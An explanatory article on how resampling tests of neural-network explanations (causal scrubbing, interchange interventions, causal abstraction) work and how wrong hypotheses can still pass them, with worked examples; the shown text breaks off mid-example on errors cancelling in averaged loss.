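# How wrong explanations of neural networks can pass resampling tests

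## What a resampling test does and what a pass means

A neural network puts an input, such as a passage of text, through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, but a list of millions of numbers does not explain how the network arrives at its output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations. They might claim, for example, that one component of a language model finds the previous occurrence of a word and another copies whatever came after it.

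Researchers often test an explanation of a neural network by changing the network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain activation carries only one piece of information. Replacing it with the activation from another input in the dataset that shares this information should then leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers call this replacement a resampling ablation. The claim passes the test if the behaviour stays the same, but if the behaviour deteriorates, some part of the claim is wrong. A claim that is wrong or leaves out something important can also pass, which is called a false acceptance.

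Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and six colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, introduced a general version of this test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They thought the field had relied on ad hoc checks, which a reader could assess only by understanding both the explanation and the network in depth. They wanted a procedure that derives its checks mechanically from the explanation as stated.

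### Writing a claim as a hypothesis

Such a procedure needs a precise claim, and the Redwood team states claims in terms of computational graphs. A computational graph represents each step of a calculation as a node, with arrows carrying its result to the steps that use it. In a neural network, a node may be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) or a whole layer. The researcher chooses the level of detail and may also rearrange the graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new version gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.

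A hypothesis consists of three things, written (G, I, c). G is the model's computational graph. I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3. The correspondence c assigns each node of I to a node of G. It cannot assign two nodes of I to the same node of G, and for every arrow between two nodes of I, G must have an arrow between their counterparts. Some nodes of G usually have no counterpart in I. By leaving them out, the researcher claims that they don't matter for the behaviour under study.

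The correspondence pairs an activation with a feature but includes no rule for translating a value of the feature into a value of the activation. Causal scrubbing therefore checks only that whenever two inputs give the same value at a node of I, the activations at the matching node of G are interchangeable. This is a weaker claim than "this activation represents this feature". Redwood Research considered it enough for a meaningful test but acknowledged from the start that the test would not eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

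### Causal scrubbing on a small example

In the paper's example, each input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C of the model process the numbers, and node D combines the results. The behaviour to explain is the model's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the label (lower is better). The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second number is above 3, and D outputs "true" if at least one check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and node C play no part.

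This hypothesis implies that certain swaps are harmless. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent at A because the first number is above 3 in both, so a tester can run the model on (5, 6, 7) but insert A's activation from (8, 0, 4). The inputs are not equivalent at B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. They are equivalent at D, since each contains at least one qualifying number. If the hypothesis treats a value as unimportant, its replacement can come from any input. This applies to the activation of C, the second and third numbers on their way into A, and the first and third numbers on their way into B.

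All these swaps are hard to make in an ordinary run of the model, because there is only one copy of the input and the first number reaches both A and B. Under the hypothesis, that number matters for A but not for B, so the tester needs to change it for B while holding it fixed for A. Causal scrubbing solves this by unfolding the graph into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. The tester can then swap an activation by changing the copies of the input upstream of it.

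The algorithm begins at the output and works backwards, drawing a new input from the dataset at each node. Suppose the draws come out as follows:

| Node | Input drawn | Condition on the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (5, 6, 7), label true | None |
| D | (1, 9, 2) | First or second number above 3, as in the reference |
| A | (0, 4, 8) | First number not above 3, as in the draw for D |
| B | (7, 8, 3) | Second number above 3, as in the draw for D |
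| C | (2, 2, 6) | None |

Each node receives only part of its draw. Node A receives the 0 from its own draw, but its second and third numbers come from another random input. Node B likewise keeps only the 8. The model then computes D from these mixed inputs, and the tester compares the result with the reference input's label, "true". None of the original numbers (5, 6 and 7) remain. The reason for the answer has also changed, because the first two numbers in the reference were both above 3 and now only the second is. If the hypothesis is correct, the output is still "true". If A actually depends on the sum of the first two numbers, or if D uses C, the output will often be wrong. The tester repeats this for many reference inputs, and the average loss over all of them is the scrubbed loss.

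Under this procedure, each node of the interpretation receives the same joint distribution of inputs as it would on ordinary data. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that, of all the ways to fill the copies of the input that meet this condition, the procedure produces the most random one, i.e., the one with maximum entropy.

The hypothesis doesn't specify whether unimportant activations should all come from the same random input. The Redwood team uses one draw for all the unimportant inputs to a given node and separate draws for different nodes. More independent draws would allow more swaps and make the hypothesis more specific. But if every unimportant activation had its own draw, the result would depend on how finely the researcher happened to divide the graph.

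### From scrubbed loss to loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of, say, 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. Redwood's team rescales it:

Loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled-label loss) / (model loss − shuffled-label loss)

The model loss is the loss of the intact model. The tester gets the shuffled-label loss by pairing the model's outputs with labels at random, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. The intact model thus scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%. If the model loss is 0.1, the shuffled-label loss is 2.1 and the scrubbed loss is 0.5, the hypothesis recovers (0.5 − 2.1) / (0.1 − 2.1), or 80%.

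According to the appendix, this figure is an aid for comparing losses and should not be read as "80% of the model explained". It can be negative, when the swaps do more damage than shuffling the labels, and it can exceed 100%, when the scrubbed model does better than the intact one. Even a well-calibrated guess that ignores the input would score above 0%, because its loss is lower than the shuffled-label loss, which heavily penalises a confident model for its confident mistakes.

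The score compares averages over the dataset rather than outputs on individual inputs. The Redwood team chose this because part of what a network does is noise, and comparing full outputs would require the researcher to explain the noise too. But averaging also lets some false hypotheses pass, because their errors cancel out.

### Why the replacement comes from another input

When causal scrubbing appeared, many researchers ablated a component by setting its activations to 0 (zero ablation) or to their average over the dataset (mean ablation), rather than by resampling. The choice depends on what one means by saying that a component does not matter. If it meant that the model does not use the activations at all, replacing them with enormous numbers should have no effect. Doing so would ruin the performance of almost any model, and few researchers intend such a claim. Redwood Research proposed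 a different reading, that the activations may need to stay within their usual range but carry no task-relevant information about the particular input. Resampling tests this claim by inserting the activation from a random input, which keeps the values in their usual range but breaks their link to the current input.

The team first objects that zero and mean ablation put the model into states that never occur in normal operation. A component may be unable to produce 0 or its mean activation. If its activations form a ring, for instance, their mean lies in the empty middle.

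Mean ablation can also have an arbitrary effect on measured performance. The appendix describes a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when one of its modules, which is irrelevant to the data in question, is set to its mean activation. On a subset of the data where the model's predictions are already too high, mean ablation increases the error, so the module looks useful. On a subset where they are too low, the same ablation improves performance.

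Finally, zero and mean ablation remove variation, and the rest of the model may respond to its absence. The appendix describes a hypothetical example, which it calls somewhat unrealistic, of a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2. During training, the developers switched modules off at random (dropout), and the model learned to fall back on a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance holds up and M2 appears to have done nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input keeps M2 active but makes it supply wrong information, so performance drops, which reveals M2's role.

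These arguments seem sound for single activations, but the first objection still partly applies to resampling. Each activation is normal on its own, but the combination may never occur on any real input. The Redwood team accepts that the mixed inputs should keep some of the correlations of ordinary data, and says it does not know exactly which ones matter.

### Interchange interventions and circuit scores

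A related family of tests checks whether the network's behaviour changes when the interpretation predicts it should. In an interchange intervention, the tester runs the model on a base input, copies in an activation from a run on a source input, and makes the matching change in the interpretation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The interpretation has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Suppose the base input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, so the answer is "false", and the source input has a matching second pair. Setting the second variable to its source value changes the interpretation's answer to "true". The tester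 then copies the neurons that supposedly hold this variable (four of them, in the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand) from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "true". A network that ignored these neurons would fail this test, but swapping them in causal scrubbing would not reveal the problem, because every swap there should leave the explained behaviour intact.

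Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the model and the interpretation give the same output. It depends on the distribution of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the source is always identical to the base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the accuracy with which the interpretation predicts the model's outputs. IIA would then provide no evidence about the inside of the model. IIA also depends on the alignment map, which specifies which activations, or directions among them, represent each variable of the interpretation.

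Other researchers make the more modest claim that certain parts of a model carry out a task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly does this. The tester calculates a circuit's faithfulness score by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. For example, researchers used mean ablation in this way when they studied how the language model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the Redwood work, Chan and colleagues write that ablations are generally suited to testing claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each component processes. A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score even if it contains idle parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports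 that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### What follows from a pass

All of these tests assume that a true hypothesis implies a certain experimental result. In causal scrubbing, it implies that the swaps won't hurt the model's performance. If performance drops, the hypothesis must be false in at least some respect. But unharmed performance doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, because a false hypothesis may imply the same result.

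Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, came to prefer a description of the method that makes this explicit. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a critical evaluation by Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023), he said that causal scrubbing computes a prediction that follows from the hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the model's average output unchanged. The prediction is strong because there are so many swaps. But false hypotheses can imply true predictions, and Shlegeris thought this was basically why the method sometimes fails to reject them. He regretted that he and his co-authors had presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to derive a strong prediction, which the researcher can then compare with the truth.

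Shlegeris's reading is also a reply to critics who complain that causal scrubbing is too strict. Anyone who proposes a mechanism in the form (G, I, c) is committed to the swaps being harmless, and he did not see how the mechanism could be correct if they were not. He was less sure how to interpret an intermediate score.

A pass is stronger evidence when a false hypothesis would have been more likely to fail. A hypothesis that permits many drastic swaps has a high risk of failing, so its passing is more informative. If an interpretation reproduces the model's own graph, node by node and value by value, no permitted swap would change any activation. It would pass, but researchers would learn nothing about how the model works. The Redwood team describes interpretability arguments in general as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn a good earlier one.

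A false hypothesis whose prediction is true would pass even with infinitely many random draws. Sampling error is a separate problem, which arises because a tester estimates the scrubbed loss from a finite number of draws. Two runs of the same test therefore give slightly different figures, and a poor hypothesis may occasionally score well by chance. This error shrinks as the number of draws grows, and confidence intervals can express how much of it remains. In experiments with 10,000 resamples, Scheurer and colleagues found small, harmless differences between losses that should have been identical, which they attributed to sampling.

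### Hypotheses that the test rejected

The early applications of causal scrubbing, from 2022 and 2023, show that many wrong hypotheses fail, although a pass proves nothing by itself. In the clearest demonstration, Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits, and measured the scrubbed loss as a mean squared error. The true order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since their sum is the same either way. Other swaps raised the loss, and it was higher when the hypothesis got more steps wrong.

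To see why the wrong orders fail, suppose a node holds the sum of the first and second digits, but under the hypothesis it holds the sum of the first and third. The algorithm will then swap in activations from inputs whose first and third digits have the same sum as the hypothesis requires. These inputs will usually differ in the sum the node really holds, so the final total comes out wrong.

Loss-recovered percentages tend to sound better than the errors behind them. In the same task, the sum of four random digits averages 18 and has a variance of 33, so a program that ignored its input and always answered 18 would have a mean squared error of 33. On a scale where an error of 68.2 is 0% and an error of 0 is 100%, that program recovers about 52% of the loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to causal scrubbing, because its swaps keep the outputs roughly as varied as before, so a scrubbed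 model at 52% does retain some connection between input and output.

Redwood itself applied the test to trained networks, though very small ones. The first was a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already studied this network by other means, and tested three claims about it. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The second claim specified where the two counting heads get their information, and the third did the same for the depth-checking head.

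The first claim alone recovered 93% of the loss. Adding the second claim lowered this to 88%, adding the third instead lowered it to 84%, and all three together recovered 72%. Redwood Research had expected a decline, since more specific claims permit more swaps, often stacked several layers deep. But a completely accurate hypothesis would have shown no decline, so the team concluded that its account was subtly wrong in several ways, which the 93% score for the vaguest version had not revealed. The team had either missed some routes by which information travels or misidentified some of the features the model uses.

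The second application was to induction heads in a language model with two attention layers. An induction head helps continue repeated patterns. If "AB" occurred earlier in the text and the text now ends in "A", the head raises the probability of "B". An attention head has three kinds of input: queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and values, which determine what it copies. The team first tested the standard account, in which the queries and values come directly from the words and the keys come from first-layer attention to the preceding word. On text where induction is likely to help, this hypothesis recovered only 35%. The team then revised it to let information flow through additional routes, and the final version recovered 86%.

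The failure at 35% showed that a widely accepted account left out much of what these heads depend on. The rise to 86% is harder to interpret. When a researcher adds a route to a hypothesis, the algorithm can no longer swap freely along that route, so the improvement may come partly from a more accurate description and partly from a less demanding test.

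## Matching outputs with a different mechanism inside

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions check a network's output but not what its intermediate activations represent. A hypothesis (G, I, c) can therefore pass because its interpretation I fits the model's outputs, even if the model reaches them by other steps. The interpretation may be too coarse to specify any steps, may be empty, or may include steps the model never performs. A test that catches one of these errors can miss another.

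### One node for a whole algorithm

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input in the domain. They are intensionally equivalent if they also compute it by the same steps. Quicksort and mergesort, two common methods of sorting a list, are extensionally but not intensionally equivalent. Both turn any list into the same sorted list, such as (3, 1, 4, 2) into (1, 2, 3, 4), but they use different steps. Quicksort picks one element, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones and then sorts each group in the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results.

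Suppose that part of a network sorts a list, and a researcher represents this part by a single node of I, labelled "sorted list". Causal scrubbing may then replace this part's result with its result on another input that gives the same sorted list. The swap leaves the list unchanged whether the network runs quicksort, mergesort or something else. A researcher who had quicksort in mind would see the hypothesis pass and might conclude that the network runs quicksort.

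In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a graph that compares two numbers. The graph takes several steps to reach its answer, but their misleading interpretation has a single node that makes the comparison directly. They tested it on random digits from 1 to 9, with 10,000 resamples, and measured the mean absolute error. The correct and misleading interpretations both had an error of 0, while random labels had an error of 0.49. Labels unrelated to the input should produce about that much error, because the first number is larger in 36 of the 81 possible pairs, so two labels picked at random disagree 49% of the time.

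For positive numbers, checking whether x is greater than y always gives the same answer as checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y, so comparing outputs can't tell the two checks apart. They disagree when x is 1 and y is −1. Extensional equivalence always depends on the set of inputs. A commenter noticed that the two calculations in the experiment have a similar limit. They match only if both numbers have the same sign, which was true of every test input.

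The hypothesis that passed was that a certain part of the graph computes a certain comparison, which is true. It is wrong to read this as a claim about how the graph makes the comparison. Scheurer and colleagues called the point trivial in theory but found it easy to miss in practice, especially when there is an obvious algorithm for the job. They recommend reading every node as "some algorithm that computes this".

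The usual reply is that a researcher who makes a claim about the algorithm should include its steps in the interpretation I. A commenter on the post argued, and its authors agreed, that causal scrubbing can tell the two sorting methods apart if I splits quicksort into several nodes. Suppose the network runs mergesort on lists of four numbers. One node sorts the first two numbers, another sorts the last two, and a final node merges them. The researcher claims that the network runs quicksort and that the node for the first two numbers holds all the numbers smaller than the first element, in order. Under this hypothesis, (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 2, 1) are equivalent at that node, because in both lists the numbers below 3 are 1 and 2. But the node holds (1, 3) for the first list and (3, 4) for the second. If causal scrubbing replaces (1, 3) with (3, 4) when the network runs on the first list,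 the network merges (3, 4) with (2, 4) and returns (2, 3, 4, 4) instead of (1, 2, 3, 4).

Splitting a node makes the claim more specific, but the test still can't distinguish between different ways of computing each part. For example, there are many ways to find the numbers smaller than the first element. Only an interpretation that covers every neuron would leave few or no alternatives, and it would hardly be simpler than the network. Redwood Research prefers the more specific of two otherwise equal hypotheses, but it left the definition of "specific" out of the method and had not worked out how to reward specific explanations.

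Stricter criteria would not reject coarse claims, and arguably they shouldn't. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They start from a graph with variables for every comparison, every number carried along and every partly sorted list. Then they drop the comparisons and the carried numbers, merge the successive passes and keep only the values on which the passes settle. The resulting model maps unsorted lists to sorted ones, and it is a valid abstraction of bubble sort, but it would be equally valid for quicksort. A coarse interpretation omits detail on purpose, and it misleads only when a reader infers the missing detail from it.

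### Interpretations that permit no swaps

A hypothesis can also pass because the tester has nothing to swap. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) describes an interpretation with one node for every node of the network's graph G, in which each node stores the values of all its parents. The interpretation computes nothing and passes the input through the graph unchanged.

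The earlier model receives three numbers and outputs "true" if the first or second is above 3. In this interpretation, the node for D stores everything that reaches it, including all three numbers. An input is therefore equivalent to (5, 6, 7) at D only if its numbers are also 5, 6 and 7. The same applies to A, B and C. Every draw returns the original numbers, so the scrubbed run is identical to an ordinary run. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, whatever the model computes.

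This interpretation is wrong as well as uninformative, because the model outputs "true" or "false" and I outputs a list of numbers. Causal scrubbing does not detect this mismatch because it uses I only to decide which inputs are equivalent and never compares the output of I with the output of G. An interchange intervention does compare them, so it would reveal the mismatch on the first attempt.

Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* that causal scrubbing does not establish that interventions on I and G correspond, because it makes no interventions on I. They represent the test by a much simpler model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the tester has made the swaps. On this view, a pass is evidence that the behaviour survives a certain set of swaps, and the rest of I only helps to choose the set. A commenter on the comparison by Jenner and colleagues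 replied that the rule against changing the values in I is not fundamental to causal scrubbing, but that nobody had yet written up a version without it.

Researchers can easily write a partly empty interpretation, though few would propose a completely empty one. Whenever a node of I stores more information than the model uses at that point, the tester cannot make some swaps that might have exposed an error elsewhere.

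A hypothesis can also become empty when the researcher rewrites the model's graph, which causal scrubbing allows as long as the outputs stay the same. Many such rewrites are useful. For example, a researcher who has a formula that predicts a component's activation can rewrite the activation as the prediction plus an error term and claim that only the prediction matters. Causal scrubbing then replaces the error term with its value on other inputs. If the formula is poor, the error term contains important information and replacing it hurts performance.

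But the same rule allows a researcher to replace the whole network with a lookup table that lists its output for every input. An accurate hypothesis about the table can then pass, although the test no longer touches any of the network's activations. If the model performs perfectly, the researcher can even replace the entire calculation with the constant 0, because the function under study includes the loss, which is 0 on every input. Redwood Research itself points out both rewrites, and states that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not to rule out interpretations that aren't mechanistic.

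Participants in the discussion of the comparison disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that if any rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. Another valued the graph mainly for its causal relationships and for breaking the problem into smaller pieces, and did not consider it important in itself, but accepted that some applications might call for limits on rewriting. The case for limits seems strong for a researcher who wants to know how the network works, because a lookup table records only what the network does on each input and leaves out everything that happens inside.

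### Steps that never affect the output

An interpretation can allow many swaps and still describe steps the model does not perform. Suppose node C in the three-number model checks whether the third number is above 3, and D receives the result but ignores it. A researcher adds a node to the interpretation, I, that checks whether the third number is even, assigns this node to C, and has the output of I ignore it too.

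This hypothesis passes both kinds of test. Causal scrubbing replaces C's activation with its activation on another input whose third number is also even (or also odd). This doesn't change the output, because D doesn't depend on C. An interchange intervention at C changes neither the network's output nor the hypothesis's, so they still agree. Yet C cannot represent whether the number is even, because its activation is the same for 4 and 5.

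Jenner and colleagues call such additions hallucinated circuits. In the extreme case where G and I always output the same constant, I can contain any circuits and still be accepted. They suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule out superfluous steps, but they don't know whether it would fully solve the problem. A researcher can find a step that has no effect by examining I alone, since changing that step never changes I's output. A variable that does affect the output but includes distinctions the model has discarded is harder to notice. For example, I might store the first number exactly and later check whether it is above 3, while the model's activation records only the result of this check. The outputs agree after every swap, even though I wrongly implies that the activation contains the exact number.

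The tests compare only outputs because these are already in a comparable form. To compare intermediate values, a tester would need to know which activation corresponds to which value of the interpretation, and c does not include this information. The tester can make the swap in an interchange intervention without it, because the source input determines both the activation to copy into G and the matching value to copy into I. But once the effects have spread through both graphs, the tester has no way to tell which values of I the new activations at the intermediate nodes correspond to.

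Full causal abstraction closes this gap by requiring, for each node of I, a map that translates activations of G into values of I. The tester can then intervene on G, let the effects spread and translate the resulting activations, or translate the intervention first, carry it out in I and let the effects spread there. I is a causal abstraction of G if both procedures give the same values at every node of I, for every intervention that has a translation. The hypothesis in the example about even numbers fails because the map for C would have to translate the same activation, "above 3", into "even" when the number is 4 and "odd" when it is 5, which no map can do.

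### When a perfect IIA is enough

An IIA of 100% does not generally establish a causal abstraction, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, identify a special case in which it does. The interpretation must have a single intermediate variable, V, and the researcher must test every ordered pair of a base input b and a source input s. If the original interpretation has more than one intermediate variable, the researcher keeps one and folds the others into the remaining steps, which is called marginalisation.

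Let I(b; V ← s) be the output of I on the base input when V has the value it takes on the source input, and let G(b; c(V) ← s) be the output of the network after the matching swap. The condition for a causal abstraction is then:

I(b; V ← s) = κ(G(b; c(V) ← s)) for every b and s

Here κ converts the network's output into the form that I uses, for instance by picking the answer with the highest probability. An IIA of 100% over all pairs satisfies this condition. The paper also proves a version for training. If the loss on every pair is non-negative and is 0 only when the outputs match, a total loss of 0 means they match on every pair.

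When an interpretation has only one intermediate variable, nothing lies between that variable and the output, so comparing outputs after a swap checks everything downstream. But changing the first of two variables in sequence should also give the second a particular value. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't check this value because it measures only whether the final outputs match. Jenner and colleagues stress that the proof therefore does not extend to interpretations with several intermediate variables.

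Even with one variable, the result depends on defining causal abstraction by outputs, as the equation does. Geiger and colleagues' later *Causal Abstraction* adds that the abstraction relationship fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable. An interpretation whose only intermediate variable is "the third number is even", assigned to C, satisfies the equation but fails for this reason. Under this stricter definition, a perfect IIA is sufficient only if each activation also corresponds to a single value of V.

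Interchange interventions can still reveal a difference in mechanism between two functions that agree on every ordinary input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, x and y, are both 1. One hidden unit has the value 0.45x + 0.05y, another has the value 0.05x + 0.5y, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

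The hypothesis is that one unit stores x and the other stores y. One test uses (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, and copies over the value of the unit that supposedly stores x. In the interpretation, both values are now 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, the copied unit contributes 0.45 and the other contributes 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". The network disagrees with the interpretation on 6 of the 32 possible interchange interventions across both units, so its IIA is 81.25% even though its outputs are perfect. Training the network on such a swap for a single update raised its IIA to 100% and left its ordinary answers unchanged.

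This network has only four inputs, so a tester can try every pair. A language model has far too many inputs for that, so researchers estimate IIA from random pairs. A score of 100% on a sample does not satisfy the condition, even when the interpretation has a single variable.

### Swapping one node at a time

Early interchange interventions changed one variable of the interpretation at a time. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that one location in the network holds x + y, another holds z, and the network adds the two. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base value at the x + y location with the source value should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The tester checks this for every pair of inputs, then does the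 same for the location of z. If all the checks succeed, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the interpretation is a valid abstraction of the network.

Jenner and colleagues built an example where separate checks of this kind are not enough. The model has five nodes that each compute whether the input is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. The interpretation correctly describes only one of these nodes. It also replaces the majority rule with one that requires at least four of the five nodes to be true.

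| Node | What G computes | What I has in its place | Values in I on inputs 1, 7 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Input is between 5 and 10 | Input is at least 5 | False, true, true |
| 3 and 4 | Input is between 5 and 10 | Input is at most 10 | True, true, false |
| 5 | Input is between 5 and 10 | Input is between 5 and 10 | False, true, false |
| Output | At least three nodes are true | At least four nodes are true | False, true, false |

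Swapping a single node never changes the output of G or I. In G, the other four nodes still have the same value and form a majority. In I, all five nodes are true on input 7, so at least four remain true after any single swap and the output doesn't change. On inputs 1 and 18, three nodes of I are false, so at least two remain false and the output stays false. G and I therefore give the same output after every single-node intervention, and the hypothesis has an IIA of 100%.

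The error appears when the tester changes several nodes together. Suppose the base input is 7, and the tester copies nodes 1 and 2 from a run on 18 and node 3 from a run on 1. Nothing changes in the interpretation, since 18 is at least 5 and 1 is at most 10, so its output is still "true". In the model, however, all three copied nodes are false and form a majority, so the output changes to "false".

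Causal scrubbing makes such joint swaps automatically. Suppose the dataset consists of 1, 7 and 18 in equal proportions, and the reference input is 7. For nodes 1 and 2, the algorithm can draw 7 or 18, because both are at least 5. For nodes 3 and 4, it can draw 1 or 7. For node 5, it can draw only 7. Each of the first four nodes in G therefore has an even chance of being true, while the fifth is always true. The output stays "true" if at least two of the first four are true, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely cases. On reference inputs 1 and 18, at most two nodes can become true, so the output remains "false". The average share of "true" outputs falls from 1/3 to 11/48, or about 23%, so the test detects a problem.

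Majority votes among identical nodes may be rare in trained networks, but the example needs only five nodes and a simple rule. Jenner and colleagues concluded that any intervention-based method should allow several simultaneous interventions. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows them, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The shape-matching task described earlier has 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of base and source when the tester swaps one intermediate variable, and 531,441 when both variables receive values from separate sources. A tester can only sample the combinations for larger interpretations, and Jenner and colleagues were not sure how much of the benefit of joint interventions remains with sampling.

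Testing several variables together still does not expose invented steps. If a step influences neither output, adding it to a joint swap will not make the outputs disagree. To find invented steps, the tester has to compare intermediate values.

### How the criteria differ

Locally consistent abstraction, which Erik Jenner had proposed before the comparison, checks intermediate values one step of the calculation at a time, without following an intervention all the way to the output. Like full causal abstraction, it uses a translation map for each node. Translating the activations of a node's parents and then computing the node's value in I must give the same result as computing the node's activation in G and then translating it. The tester may learn the maps from data, and the hypothesis passes if any set of maps works, as long as the output keeps its original meaning. The test catches steps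 in the hypothesis that the model does not perform, even if they have no effect on the output.

Finding the maps can be difficult. Suppose a node of G holds a scrambled version of the input, and the corresponding node of I holds the input itself. If the scrambling is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as in some cryptographic functions, the tester will never find the map, and a correct hypothesis may fail. A tester who learns the maps also risks making a wrong explanation fit the network.

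Because locally consistent abstraction checks one step at a time, it also keeps small errors from accumulating. Jenner and colleagues imagine a model that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to small changes. The model calculates with 64-bit numbers, while the interpretation describes the same calculation in 32-bit. Each step is almost exactly right, so locally consistent abstraction finds only a small error. In causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, the rounding errors grow from step to step until the outputs have nothing in common, and the interpretation looks completely wrong.

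If a local check succeeded exactly on every possible input and combination of activations, it would guarantee that the two graphs agree as a whole, but testers check far less than that. Locally consistent abstraction, for instance, often accepts an interpretation that includes only one of two duplicate mechanisms. The other criteria reject that interpretation because they test how unusual combinations of activations affect the output. Causal scrubbing is more lenient in another respect, since it compares average outputs, so errors on individual inputs can cancel.

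However, causal scrubbing is stricter than the others in how thoroughly it mixes inputs. It unfolds the graph into a tree, so it can combine activations from more inputs than an intervention on the original graph allows, and it may reject a hypothesis that the others accept. Jenner and colleagues show that full causal abstraction implies both locally consistent abstraction and perfect IIA. They believe no other implications hold between the criteria, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair.

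The table shows which false or misleading hypotheses each criterion accepts. The column for IIA assumes a score of 100%.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Locally consistent abstraction | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node stands for a whole algorithm, and the reader assumes the wrong algorithm | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every node stores all its inputs | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
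| Invented steps never affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Five-node majority example | Rejects | Accepts with single-node swaps, rejects with joint swaps | Rejects | Rejects |
| Errors on individual inputs cancel in the average | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Only one of two duplicate mechanisms appears in I | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |

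## Errors that cancel in the average score

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a false hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss if the swaps reduce the loss on some inputs and raise it by the same total amount on others. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and consider it worse than the failure to tell quicksort from mergesort, because a hypothesis can pass this way even if it gets the model's outputs wrong.

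### Two false hypotheses that leave the loss unchanged

In the first example, each input is a pair of bits (00, 01, 10 or 11), and all four pairs are equally common. The label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (XOR). The model always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit, which is false for 01 and 10.

Under this hypothesis the first bit doesn't matter, so the tester can replace any input with one that has the same second bit:

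| Reference input | Label | Model's output | Model's error | Possible draws | Scrubbed output | Scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The model's average error is 0.5. The scrubbed error is 0 or 1 with equal probability on every input, so its average is also 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues measured 0.51, a difference small enough to be sampling error. They describe this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the percentage is strictly undefined because random labels also have an error of 0.5, so the formula divides 0 by 0.

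The second example uses a model that does much better than chance. Each input consists of three digits from 0 to 9 and a last element that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the sum of all four. The model calculates this sum and adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last element does not affect the model's output.

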